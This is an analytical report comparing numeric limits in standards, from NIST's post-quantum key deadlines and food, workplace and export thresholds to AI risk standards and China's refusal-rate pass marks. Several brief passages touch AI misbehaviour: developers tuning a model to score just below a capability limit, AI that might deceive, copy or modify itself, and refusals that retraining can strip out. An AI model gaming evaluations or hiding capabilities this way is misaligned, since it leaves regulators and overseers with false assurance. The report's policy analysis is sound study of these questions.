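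NIST published its final plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), on 27 October 2026. The plan deprecates the old public-key algorithms after 2030 and disallows them after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). The draft had deprecated only the weaker keys and moved the stronger ones straight from acceptable to disallowed. When Moody (2024) announced the draft on a public mailing list in *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, a reader replied that this approach seemed odd and suggested deprecating everything in 2030 or 2033. The final version deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at all approved key sizes after 2030, according to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026).

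Other organisations have set earlier dates for particular systems.

| Who set the date | What must change | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | New equipment for US national security systems | 1 January 2027 |
| Google | Certificate issuers' keys on the P-256 elliptic curve, in Chrome | 15 March 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| White House | Key exchange in the most sensitive civilian federal systems | End of 2030 |
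| White House | Digital signatures in the same systems | End of 2031 |
| NIST | All remaining use of RSA and elliptic curves under its standards | End of 2035 |

Setting a date does not guarantee that anyone will be ready by then. EconoTimes reports that NIST estimates full adoption could take 10 to 20 years. It also reports that, in a government audit from October 2026, none of 24 federal agencies had fully carried out the three preparatory steps that the auditors examined.

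### What AI did to the schedule in 2026

*Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 9 November 2026) reported that DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, had found two ways to reduce the cost of attacking 1024-bit RSA. Keys of 2048 bits and longer remained secure. NIST had disallowed new signatures with 1024-bit keys almost 13 years earlier, so the attacks posed little risk to organisations that had followed its schedule.

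An earlier discovery was harder to fit into a schedule. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that Mythos Preview had helped to weaken HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a post-quantum standard and that had survived two years of expert review. According to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026), breaking the smallest test version required 2⁶⁴ operations before the discovery and 2³⁸ after. That 26-bit loss, which took the model about 60 hours, equals 39 years of steady hardware progress at one bit every 18 months.

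No production system used HAWK, and its designers withdrew it after confirming the result. Such withdrawals are a normal part of NIST's process. Dustin Moody, who leads the agency's post-quantum work, said in *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration* (2026) that every evaluation round had removed at least one algorithm because of new flaws. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) notes that a complete attack of this kind is very easy to verify, since anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. Smaller improvements to an attack are harder to check.

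On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, but they named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Johnson (2026) points out that neither the companies nor the government had revealed whether the findings weaken the affected systems or break them completely.

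Without that information, outsiders cannot tell which row of NIST's table is still right. Some rule-setters are already departing from the table. On 3 December, 37 days after publishing its final timetable, NIST told Johnson that it was planning a "more aggressive" one. NIST (2026) also called for reassessing how long the old algorithms would remain adequate. The same day, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) gave issuers 102 days to stop relying on P-256 keys. NIST's table rates P-256 as stronger than RSA-2048 (128 bits against 112), yet Google set no new deadline for RSA-2048 and gave no reason for singling out P-256.

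A reasonable argument for secrecy is that a published method could reach attackers before most organisations have replaced the affected systems. But cryptographers trust an algorithm largely because outsiders have tried to break it and published what they found. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the government should brief cryptographers and let them talk, with NIST rather than NSA as its public voice. He also cites a Reuters report that NSA had made the companies shut down AI cryptography research.

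Shortly before, Anthropic had published a separate paper on two of NIST's post-quantum algorithms. Online rumours had suggested that RSA-2048 was broken, but once the paper was out, experts could see that it had no effect on current encryption, and NIST could assess it and keep its standards. By contrast, only a small group can assess the December findings, so everyone else has to take the new deadlines on trust.

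### Which conditions AI capabilities lack

Cryptographers can use bits of security as a common unit to compare RSA with elliptic curves and to estimate how much a new attack weakens each. AI testers have no formula that converts a success rate on TLO into one on Zero Energy, so a committee would have to start again whenever models became too capable for its test.

The evidence for key-length limits comes from public attempts to break the algorithms. No one can prove that RSA-2048 has no undiscovered weakness, but researchers have been trying to break RSA since the 1970s, and succeeding would earn them recognition. Outsiders cannot accumulate a comparable record of testing on an AI model that its developer will soon replace, and they often lack access to the most informative tests.

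Complying also takes little extra computation per key. Doubling an RSA key from 1024 to 2048 bits multiplies the attacker's work by a billion and the owner's signing work by about eight, and signing still takes only milliseconds on a modern computer. Replacing old equipment is expensive, as the card terminals showed, but the owner ends up with a more secure product. A capability limit, by contrast, can force a developer to delay or restrict the product that customers are paying for.

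The low cost of longer keys also let NIST set the minimum so far beyond any attacker's budget that nobody had to decide how many broken keys society should tolerate. An AI capability limit with a similar margin would rule out models that millions of people already use, because the skills a model uses to find and fix software flaws also help it to attack.

An AI committee could still copy the expiry date, which the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold lacks. To let NIST change dates without reopening the measurements, the draft revision of the *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025) keeps the comparison of strengths but moves the approval dates to a separate publication. An AI standard could likewise contain the test and the levels, while a shorter document gave the current limit and its expiry date. NIST could leave 112-bit strength in place from 2014 to 2030, but an AI limit would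 have to lapse much sooner because AISI has found that cyber capabilities are growing fast.

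## Where numeric limits stalled, froze or were left to the user

NIST can change a minimum key length after public comment, without needing anyone else's vote. A limit may take years to pass, or may never change again, when dozens of governments must agree on it or a court can overturn it. Some committees have avoided the problem by leaving the number out of their standards.

### Drug residues in meat

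Codex Alimentarius, the United Nations food-standards body, sets limits on how much of a veterinary drug may remain in meat. One of its most divisive disputes was over ractopamine, a feed additive that keeps pigs lean. The proposed limits were 10 micrograms per kilogram in muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012).

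The numbers came from JECFA, a committee of independent scientists that advises Codex. According to an extract from the Codex meeting report published by the University of Reading (2011), JECFA set a safe daily intake in 2004 of up to 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight, or 60 micrograms for a 60-kilogram person. In 2010, after China submitted new measurements from pigs, JECFA estimated that people would take in about half the safe amount.

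China and the European Union still opposed the limits. China was worried about residues in pig lungs, which the limits did not cover, and said it could consider adoption once JECFA had fully assessed those residues. JECFA's secretary replied that people generally eat lung in place of other meat, and that the residues did not indicate a health concern. The EU cited doubts from its own food safety authority, but it also banned all drugs given only to promote growth, partly because of consumer concerns and animal welfare. More data might have satisfied China but probably not the EU, because any limit above zero conflicted with its ban.

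Supporters wanted Codex to decide on the scientific evidence alone. Opponents pointed out that China and the EU produced 70% of the world's pork, so a standard without their support would lack credibility. An informal group of 11 members failed to find a compromise. In 2011 the members voted against holding a vote on the limits, which stayed at Step 8, the last stage before adoption.

Supporters of the limits tried again in July 2012. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) records a vote of 92 to 41 to use secret ballots, then 68 to 64 to proceed to a decision, and then 69 to 67 to adopt the limits.

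The Codex Alimentarius Commission had settled a similar dispute over five growth hormones by secret ballot in 1995, according to its report of that year's session. It voted again in 2023 on zilpaterol, another growth promoter, as Food Safety News reported in *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter* (2023).

| Year | Substance | For | Against | Abstained | Share of votes in favour |
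|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Five growth hormones | 33 | 29 | 7 | 53% |
| 2012 | Ractopamine | 69 | 67 | 7 | 51% |
| 2023 | Zilpaterol | 88 | 49 | 11 | 64% |

None of these proposals would have reached the two-thirds majority that ISO requires. The European Community, on the losing side in 1995, also complained that a secret ballot contradicted Codex's promise of more transparency, although the EU itself asked for a secret ballot in 2012.

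Codex limits don't oblige any country to allow a drug, and the EU kept its ban after all three defeats. Countries fought over the limits because of trade law. Since the World Trade Organization's agreements took effect in 1995, a national food rule based on a Codex standard has been presumed to comply with them, while a ban stricter than Codex needs its own justification. This makes an international limit more useful to exporters, but it also gives opponents a stronger reason to block it.

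A draft of the EU's response, the Council of the European Union's *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012), argued that a slim majority undermined the standard's credibility. It suggested that Codex stop work early when members clearly cannot agree. The EU and others had already tried to stop work on zilpaterol early, opposing even a scientific evaluation on the grounds that the EU would block the resulting limit. Codex went ahead with the evaluation and took 11 more years to adopt a limit.

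Codex had held proposed limits for rBST, a hormone that increases milk production, at Step 8 since 1995, and DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015) reported that they were still there.

### American workplace limits from 1968

In 1970 the US Congress gave the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) two years to turn existing standards into law without public hearings. OSHA quickly adopted about 425 limits on chemicals in workplace air. Some came from the American Standards Association, a consensus standards body. Most originated in a 1968 list from the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), an association of specialists from government agencies and universities. ACGIH considers only health, not whether employers can afford to comply, and OSHA notes that ACGIH does not intend its values as legal limits.

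ACGIH revises its list every year, but OSHA needs a full rulemaking to change a legal limit. By 1988, OSHA had issued only 24 standards for individual substances that way. At that pace, setting limits for 428 substances would take about 300 years.

In 1989 OSHA therefore tried to set limits for 428 substances at once. It lowered 212 limits, added 164 and left 52 unchanged. About 90% of the final limits matched ACGIH's recommendations. Industry groups sued because they thought the evidence was too thin and the comment period too short. The AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, sued because it thought the limits did not protect workers enough. It also objected to giving employers four years to install equipment that already existed.

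A federal appeals court struck down all 428 exposure limits in an OSHA rule in 1992. The judgment, *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (Justia), allowed OSHA to combine many substances in one rule but required evidence for each limit. OSHA had to show that existing exposure posed a significant risk, that the new limit would substantially reduce it, and that each affected industry could comply. The Supreme Court had suggested in an earlier case that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death could count as significant.

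The judges found errors in both directions. OSHA's limit for bismuth telluride appeared to rest on a single study, which had found almost no effects in animals at several times that concentration. Its limit for vinyl bromide would still have allowed 40 extra deaths per 1,000 workers, forty times the Supreme Court's example. OSHA had judged whether dry cleaners could afford a limit on one solvent by comparing their costs with the profits of a sector that included barbers and funeral homes.

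The court accepted that OSHA probably could not have analysed every substance in the time available, and told the agency to ask Congress to change the law. OSHA's *Air Contaminants* (1993) then revoked the new limits, which put the older ones back in force.

In 2014, 95% of OSHA's exposure limits had not changed since 1971, according to Claims Journal (2014). OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014) reports that the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, had supported an update in 2011, so business opposition is only part of the reason. Most parties could agree that the list was out of date and still challenge the new number for their own chemical. In July 2026, AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists, reported that OSHA had reopened 14 proposals for comment, but these concerned respirators.

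OSHA now describes many of its limits as outdated and inadequate. It publishes newer values from ACGIH and others beside them and recommends that employers consider using the newer values instead. Many large companies already have stricter limits of their own.

### Medical devices and automated cars

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels" (ISO (2019)). ISO confirmed the text unchanged in 2025.

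A single numeric risk limit would make little sense for all medical devices. Doctors may reasonably use a heart pump that kills one patient in a hundred if most patients would die without it, but nobody would accept that rate from a thermometer. The standard's lack of a number does not seem to be the result of people arguing for one and losing.

The drawback is that two makers of the same device can choose different levels. Suppose one manufacturer of drug pumps accepts one serious injury per 100,000 treatments and another accepts one per million. Over two million treatments, the first would tolerate 20 injuries and the second two, and both could meet the standard. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, gives an example of a much stricter policy that allows no device to carry any risk of death. It warns that a manufacturer with this policy might be unable to sell some of its products.

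Regulators limit this freedom from outside the standard. NAMSA's *Risk Management for MDR* explains that the standard has allowed manufacturers to disregard negligible risks, while European law has been stricter. The law also requires that the benefits to patients outweigh the remaining risks, so a company cannot justify a dangerous device just by setting a lenient criterion.

IEEE 2846, from the standards arm of an international engineering association, takes a similar approach to automated driving. A car's software has to make assumptions about other people, such as how suddenly a pedestrian might step into the road. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) gives the aim as a minimum set of assumptions about reasonably foreseeable behaviour. The published standard lists which assumptions a safety model must consider in each situation, but developers have to find the values themselves. A companion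 document, IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior*, describes ways to do so.

These values can make a large difference. A simplified rule for following another car at the same speed is:

safe gap = reaction distance + own braking distance − leading car's braking distance

Suppose an automated car follows another car, both travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h). The automated car takes half a second to react, covering 15 metres, and then brakes at 6 m/s², covering another 75 metres. If its developer assumes that the leading car also brakes at no more than 6 m/s², the safe gap is 15 metres. If a second developer assumes 8 m/s², the leading car stops in about 56 metres and the gap must be 34 metres. Both developers have considered the required assumption, but the first developer's car follows at less than half the distance of the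 second's.

Fixed values would be awkward, because cars cannot brake as hard on ice as on dry roads, and drivers expect pedestrians to behave differently near a school than on a motorway. As with ISO 14971, there is no sign that opponents removed a proposed set of numbers. IEEE has continued to extend the list, and a 2025 amendment covers more kinds of road user and more lane changes.

An AI committee that has not agreed on numeric values could still use this approach for risk estimates by listing the assumptions that every developer must state, such as the number of attackers and how often safeguards fail.

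### Export limits on computers and missiles

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 governments that agree on which civilian goods with military uses should need an export licence. Its consensus rule is stricter than ISO's because any member can block a change. Its members still agreed on a numeric limit for computers and raised it repeatedly.

The limit was first expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 2002 the United States raised its threshold from 6,500 to 28,000 MTOPS to match the level agreed with other governments, according to the Bureau of Export Administration (2002). The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* reports complaints from the computer industry that the measure no longer reflected the technology. The Wassenaar members agreed to replace it in December 2005, and the Bureau of Industry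 and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) added the new measure to American rules.

The new measure, weighted teraflops, counts trillions of arithmetic operations a second, weighted by processor type. The limit began at 0.75. Members raised it at meetings in 2009, 2011, 2013 and 2015, and it later reached 29, about 39 times its original level. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) and vLex's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* record two of these increases.

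All of these revisions loosened the limit. As ordinary computers became faster, a fixed number would have covered more routine sales, so manufacturers in all the member countries benefited from an increase. The record shows that a consensus body can keep a number up to date when its members want to move it in the same direction, but it offers much less evidence that such a body could tighten one.

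Members found it harder to agree on new controls after Russia, also a member, invaded Ukraine in 2022. Western governments accused Russia of blocking most proposed additions to the list. From 2023, countries including Spain, France, Britain, Canada and the United States added quantum computers to their own national lists. Several set the same threshold of 34 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, along with a maximum error rate. Like-minded governments could therefore still agree on a number, but only outside the body set up for that purpose, and their rules do not cover exporters in other countries.

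The Missile Technology Control Regime, another group of governments that decides by consensus, has had the opposite experience with revision. Since 1987 its strictest controls have applied to rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. A simple nuclear warhead weighed roughly 500 kilograms, and a range of 300 kilometres was enough to matter in a regional war. Members normally refuse to export anything that meets both limits.

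The limit is easy to state, but a designer can trade payload for range. A missile that carries 800 kilograms for 250 kilometres might carry 500 kilograms for more than 300, so the regime accounts for that trade. Sellers also design missiles to stay just below the limit. Russia has advertised the export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms. AI developers could similarly tune a model to score just below a limit.

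Large drones later made the old threshold controversial, because a slow surveillance drone can exceed both figures without resembling a ballistic missile. The United States proposed looser treatment for slower drones but could not get every member to agree. In July 2020 it announced that it would apply the looser treatment on its own, although the threshold itself had not changed.

### Which causes apply to AI

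The five standards and lists, together with the missile line, suggest several reasons why a number may fail to appear or fail to change.

| Cause | Clearest example | Does it apply to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute over values | Ractopamine | Yes for the limit, much less for the test |
| Missing data | US exposure limits of 1989 | Strongly in biology, partly in cybersecurity |
| Concentrated costs | Industry challenges to individual US limits | Yes, because a few developers would bear most of the cost |
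| No workable revision rule | US exposure limits since 1971 | Yes, and more urgently because AI changes faster |
| Geopolitical veto | Wassenaar after 2022 | Not at ISO; yes in a body where every government must agree |

The dispute over ractopamine was unusually hard to settle because one side rejected the product itself. Most people who join a committee on frontier AI accept that companies will build capable models, and they agree that a mass-casualty attack would be unacceptable. They disagree about how likely such an attack is and how much delay is worth accepting to prevent it. Better evidence could narrow the disagreement about likelihood, but it would do less to resolve disagreement over a proposed red line such as self-replication.

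For biological weapons, missing data would be a serious obstacle even if everyone had the same values. A committee that copied one company's uplift ratio would be in much the same position as OSHA when it copied ACGIH's list. The number might be sensible, but the committee could not show how much harm it would prevent. There is more evidence for cybersecurity, but estimates of losses vary so widely that much is still open to dispute.

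The effect of concentrated costs is less certain. Each industry in the OSHA case had a strong reason to contest its own limit, and a frontier developer would have at least as much at stake. But a limit can also be easier to agree on when few companies are involved, as it was with Boeing and Airbus, because each could see that its main competitor would face the same rule. AI developers may likewise accept a limit that applies to their main competitors, and resist one that exempts a foreign rival.

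The revision problem looks worse for AI than for any of these fields. Frozen exposure limits tend to become too lenient as scientists discover harm at lower doses, while frozen computing limits tend to become too strict as ordinary machines pass them. An AI capability limit could become too strict, because many models would soon pass it, or too lenient, if people found new ways to misuse them. Wassenaar's history suggests that members would find it fairly easy to raise the limit, but lowering it would mean new restrictions on models that companies were already selling.

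No single country could veto an AI limit at ISO, but a majority vote would not make the losing countries apply it. If the United States or China rejected the limit, that country's developers could continue as before unless their own government or foreign customers required compliance. The EU's response to the ractopamine vote suggests that a narrow majority can change little in a large market that disagrees.

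### The case for leaving the number open

The best argument for leaving the number open is that acceptable risk depends on context. A risk that is acceptable in a heart pump may be unacceptable in a thermometer. Likewise, a single capability limit for every kind of release could be too strict for internal research and too lenient for a public download.

This argument is a better case for setting several limits than for setting none. Committees already set different structural targets for barns and grandstands, and an AI committee could set different limits for different kinds of release. The comparison with medical devices is also imperfect, because patients usually benefit from the device that puts them at risk and can discuss the choice with a doctor. An attack carried out with an AI model's help could kill people who never used the model, so the developer has less claim to decide what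 risk is acceptable for them.

Supporters of leaving numbers open also argue that a wrong number can be worse than none. LHSFNA's *The Problem with Relying Too Much on PELs*, from an American construction workers' health fund, describes a movement called "Industrial Hygiene without Limits", whose supporters held that harm does not begin at a single number and that most legal limits were obsolete. They wanted employers to reduce exposure as far as possible instead of comparing readings with OSHA's list. OSHA itself warns that some exposures within its legal limits may be hazardous, which supports part of this view. A company that meets such a limit may stop looking for improvements, and can truthfully tell its workers that it complies with the law.

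But the 1992 ruling also shows the possible harm of having no numeric limit. It struck down new limits for 164 substances that OSHA had not previously regulated. OSHA had estimated that its whole package would prevent 683 deaths and 55,000 illnesses a year. These figures may be too high, since the court did not think OSHA had adequately supported the individual limits. Even if the true benefit was a tenth as large, employers and workers lost something when the limits were removed.

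Whether a poor number does more harm than good depends largely on what people would do without it. Large companies with their own specialists may set stricter limits anyway, while smaller ones may do only what the law requires. A lenient AI limit would do the most damage if it replaced a cautious developer's own policy, and the most good if it applied to a developer with no policy. A committee could make it less likely that its number replaces stricter policies by stating that the number is a minimum and that developers must still act on evidence of danger below it.

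## What AI standards have specified so far

By December 2026, no formal consensus standard had set a quantitative threshold for a dangerous AI capability. The main international AI standards, much like ISO 14971 for medical devices, require a company to decide how much risk is acceptable but let it choose the value. China's standard for generative AI sets pass marks, but they apply to a model's training data and answers, and a very capable model can meet them.

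### Who chooses the risk criteria

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work. It requires the organisation to set risk criteria, which it uses to judge whether a risk matters and whether to accept it. Companies can seek certification, as Anthropic did in January 2025. An auditor checks that the criteria exist and that the company applies them, but the standard gives no figure for judging whether they are too lenient.

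ISO/IEC 23894, from the same year, is guidance on AI risk. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) lists what organisations following the standard should consider when they set criteria: how to define and measure consequences and likelihood, how to determine the level of risk, how to keep measurements consistent, and how to treat several risks that occur together or in sequence. A committee would have to answer the same questions to defend a limit of 20 tasks on test T, but a company can answer all of them without choosing a number.

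NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after public consultation but without a committee ballot. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", but it advises organisations to safely stop development and deployment where catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage those risks. NIST did not define "catastrophic" by a probability or death toll, so each developer decides whether this advice applies to its own model. A 2024 supplement on generative AI suggests setting minimum thresholds for decisions on whether to release a system, but gives no values.

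General risk standards offer methods for choosing a threshold value. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes two from IEC 31010, a catalogue of assessment techniques. The first, risk-bearing capacity, is the amount of risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. This suits a bank deciding how much it can afford to lose, but it is a poor guide to AI misuse because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, and the developer might easily survive.

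The second method is to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". British nuclear regulation combines this principle with numerical bounds, treating a risk of death above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 10⁻⁶ as broadly acceptable. The AI standards have no such bounds, so two developers could each claim to have done what was practicable and still leave very different amounts of risk.

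ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, acknowledged in *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), a proposal for a new Technical Specification, that ISO/IEC 23894 does not cover the sources of risk in generative AI and that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks controls for them. The risks it lists include easier access to knowledge about malware and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The proposed document would give organisations "specific factors to consider in likelihood assessment". Its planned scope covers guidance on analysing and treating risks, but not a limit on how likely a harm may be.

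### What company frameworks have and standards lack

In October 2025, Ziosi and colleagues compared developers' own frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk standards. The frameworks name particular capabilities and link them to action. Meta's thresholds, for example, determine whether it stops development, withholds a model or releases it. But the companies rarely explain why they set a threshold where they did, or how likely and severe the harm would be at that point. Ziosi and colleagues also could not tell whether the levels within a single framework represent equal risks, so a company's fourth level for biological weapons might mean far more danger than its fourth level for automated AI research.

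They found the standards more systematic, but also abstract, slow to change and designed for AI with narrower uses. They recommend that a future standard require developers to justify their thresholds, tie them to the severity and likelihood of harm, and keep the levels consistent with one another. Each company would still choose its own threshold, but tying it to severity and likelihood would be demanding, because the company would have to write down the kind of estimate that Anterola and colleagues attempted for cybercrime. Outsiders could then see if one company was tolerating ten times as much risk as another.

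Standards also define risk differently. ISO 31000, the general standard on which ISO/IEC 23894 builds, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". ISO 14971 defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A risk threshold needs the second definition. Under the first, a company could treat a delayed product launch and a mass-casualty attack as the same kind of risk, because both threaten its objectives.

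*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found similar weaknesses. Discretionary wording limits what a regulator can verify, and companies put off specifying some commitments, which limits what anyone can assess before a risk appears. The paper concludes that the frameworks may work better as internal tools than for holding companies accountable. A standard that only required companies to have such a framework would have the same weaknesses.

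### Europe's high-risk standards and its code for general-purpose models

In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. All ten concern high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. None concerns general-purpose models as such, so even a complete set would not limit a frontier model's capabilities.

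The work has run late. The first draft to reach public enquiry was prEN 18286, on quality management, in October 2025. That month CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures meant to make the delayed standards available by the last quarter of 2026, including letting a draft go straight to publication after a successful enquiry vote.

The Act leaves numerical thresholds to the provider here too. Providers must test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit each system's purpose. A harmonised standard could specify how to calculate an error rate, but one maximum error rate would be unlikely to suit both a recruitment tool and a medical scanner.

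For general-purpose models, the Act lets developers rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. Independent experts wrote the current Code, with comments from companies, researchers and civil society, and published it in July 2025. It therefore substitutes for a consensus standard but is not one itself. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and names four risks that developers must always assess: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

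For each of these, a developer must define measurable "systemic risk tiers" based on model capabilities, including at least one tier that its models have not yet reached. The developer must also describe the safeguards each tier needs. The Code therefore requires something close to a capability threshold, but leaves developers to set the tiers.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (August 2025 version) gives an example of a measurable tier. A model reaches the cyber tier when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company would need enough security to stop most malicious attackers from stealing it. Before releasing it, the company would need to check the identity of customers who use its advanced hacking abilities. METR offers this only as an illustration and warns that the safeguards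 might not be sufficient.

Nothing in the Code requires eight hours. Suppose a second developer chose 40-hour challenges, with the same 50% success rate. That tier is also measurable. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, the second developer would reach its tier about 11 months after the first:

log₂(40 ÷ 8) × 4.7 months ≈ 10.9 months

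During those 11 months, the two companies could have equally capable models, but only the first would be required to apply the extra safeguards. A regulator could challenge the second company's choice as inappropriate, but the Code contains no figure it could cite.

### China's pass marks

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, included numbers in TC260-003, a technical document on generative AI published in February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect in November 2025. The "T" marks the standard as recommended rather than compulsory, but it carries more weight in practice because providers of public AI services have to submit a safety assessment when they register with the government.

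| What the provider checks | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of 500 or more | At least 95% refused |
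| Questions it should answer | 300 questions from a bank of 500 or more | No more than 5% refused |

The last two rows complement each other, because a provider that passed the refusal test by making its model refuse nearly everything would fail the test on ordinary questions. The document also sets a minimum number of questions for each kind of risk, which makes it harder to fill a question bank with easy cases. This partly closes the loophole in xAI's similar 5% limit, although providers still write their own questions.

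Because the test uses a sample of questions, a model can pass by luck. A model that would refuse 93% of the questions in a very large bank has about a one-in-ten chance of refusing at least 285 of 300, which is enough to pass. If it failed, the provider could draw another 300.

These numbers limit the content a model produces. The document lists 31 kinds of risk in five groups: breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services. Testers judge whether the model's output is acceptable, but they do not measure what the model could do with its safeguards off. A model able to plan a cyberattack on a hardened network would pass if it refused the questions the test expects it to refuse, and anyone who can download and retrain a model may be able to remove the refusals afterwards.

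In the 2024 document, TC260 tells providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It attaches no test or number to any of these.

Several conditions made the content limits easier to write. Chinese law already prohibited much of the content, so the committee did not have to decide what was unacceptable. An ordinary reader can judge most answers in a minute or two, whereas a test of hacking ability needs a simulated network and days of computing. A provider that fails can usually add filters or retrain the model to refuse, and still sell the same underlying product. A capability limit would have none of these advantages, so the Chinese case mainly shows that a committee can agree on sample sizes and pass marks for AI when the rest of the threshold is already settled.

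### Test methods and assessment criteria

Other projects cover how to test AI and how to check compliance. Singapore has proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, which would standardise how to test generative AI systems. w.media's *Singapore proposes new AI testing standard* (2026) reports that the proposed standard builds on the country's testing tools, including a starter kit for checking the safety and reliability of applications that use language models. SC 42 was due to discuss it in April 2026, at a meeting of more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts.

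If the project succeeds, it could supply part of what a capability threshold needs. But it grew out of testing whether ordinary applications are trustworthy, and a method that suits a customer-service chatbot may be of little use for testing an AI agent that is trying to break into a network. The committee would need to work separately on token budgets, tools and the number of attempts.

NIST's "zero drafts" project aims to speed up the earliest stage of standards work. NIST collects comments, writes a detailed draft and submits it to a standards body as a proposal, so the committee can skip some of the preparation. The first draft, from July 2026, contains templates for documenting datasets and models, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026). NIST could propose a capability test the same way, and as a government agency it would have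 no product of its own that might fail the test.

The Appia Foundation writes assessment criteria for standards that already exist. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched it in June. Its initial members include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, industrial companies such as Siemens, and the AI insurer Armilla AI. A company that builds on another firm's model could reuse the evidence from that firm's assessment instead of testing everything again.

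This would save work, but the evidence can be only as informative as the criterion behind it. If the criterion is that a developer has documented a cyber threshold and tested its model against it, a bank that uses the model would receive proof that a threshold exists but would not learn whether it was strict. Appia could write a numeric criterion itself, since its specifications are to include testing criteria. That number would come from a consortium of member companies, and an ISO committee would still have to adopt it before it became an international standard.

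Insurers may push for more quantitative standards. Armilla's chief executive said that shared criteria would let underwriters price AI risk. A measured failure rate is more useful to an insurer than a certificate that a company has a policy.

### INCITS 594202x

INCITS 594202x, *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*, is the clearest current test of whether a consensus committee will set a threshold for frontier AI. ANSI announced the project on 16 June 2026. It covers the whole process of managing risks from the most advanced general-purpose systems, and the announcement gives advanced cybersecurity and biological threats as examples. No earlier formal standard focused so directly on the dangers that company thresholds describe.

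ANSI gave no timetable and no position on thresholds. The word "framework" and the emphasis on the full risk-management process suggest a process standard, though it could still contain numbers. The INCITS committee on AI is the American advisory group to SC 42, according to INCITS's *AI*, so its members would be well placed to propose the finished text internationally.

The Frontier Model Forum's director moderated a session on the project at an ANSI conference in July. ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026) reports that speakers at the conference considered how capability thresholds and threat modelling could substitute for data that does not exist yet. Threat modelling means working out how an attacker might use a model and which steps the model would make easier. This approach is reasonable where there is no record of past harm, but it leaves the threshold's value to expert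 judgement.

The speakers also considered how to write standards that are abstract enough to last. That aim conflicts with setting numbers that soon go out of date, unless the committee publishes the current values separately, as NIST plans to do for key lengths.

The Frontier Model Forum's own work is the best indication of what the large developers may bring to the committee. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two thresholds that most companies use in sequence. The first identifies a capability that could enable extreme harm if the company added no safeguards. The second determines whether, with safeguards in place, the company may release the model or train it further. A standard could adopt this structure fairly easily, because the companies already share it.

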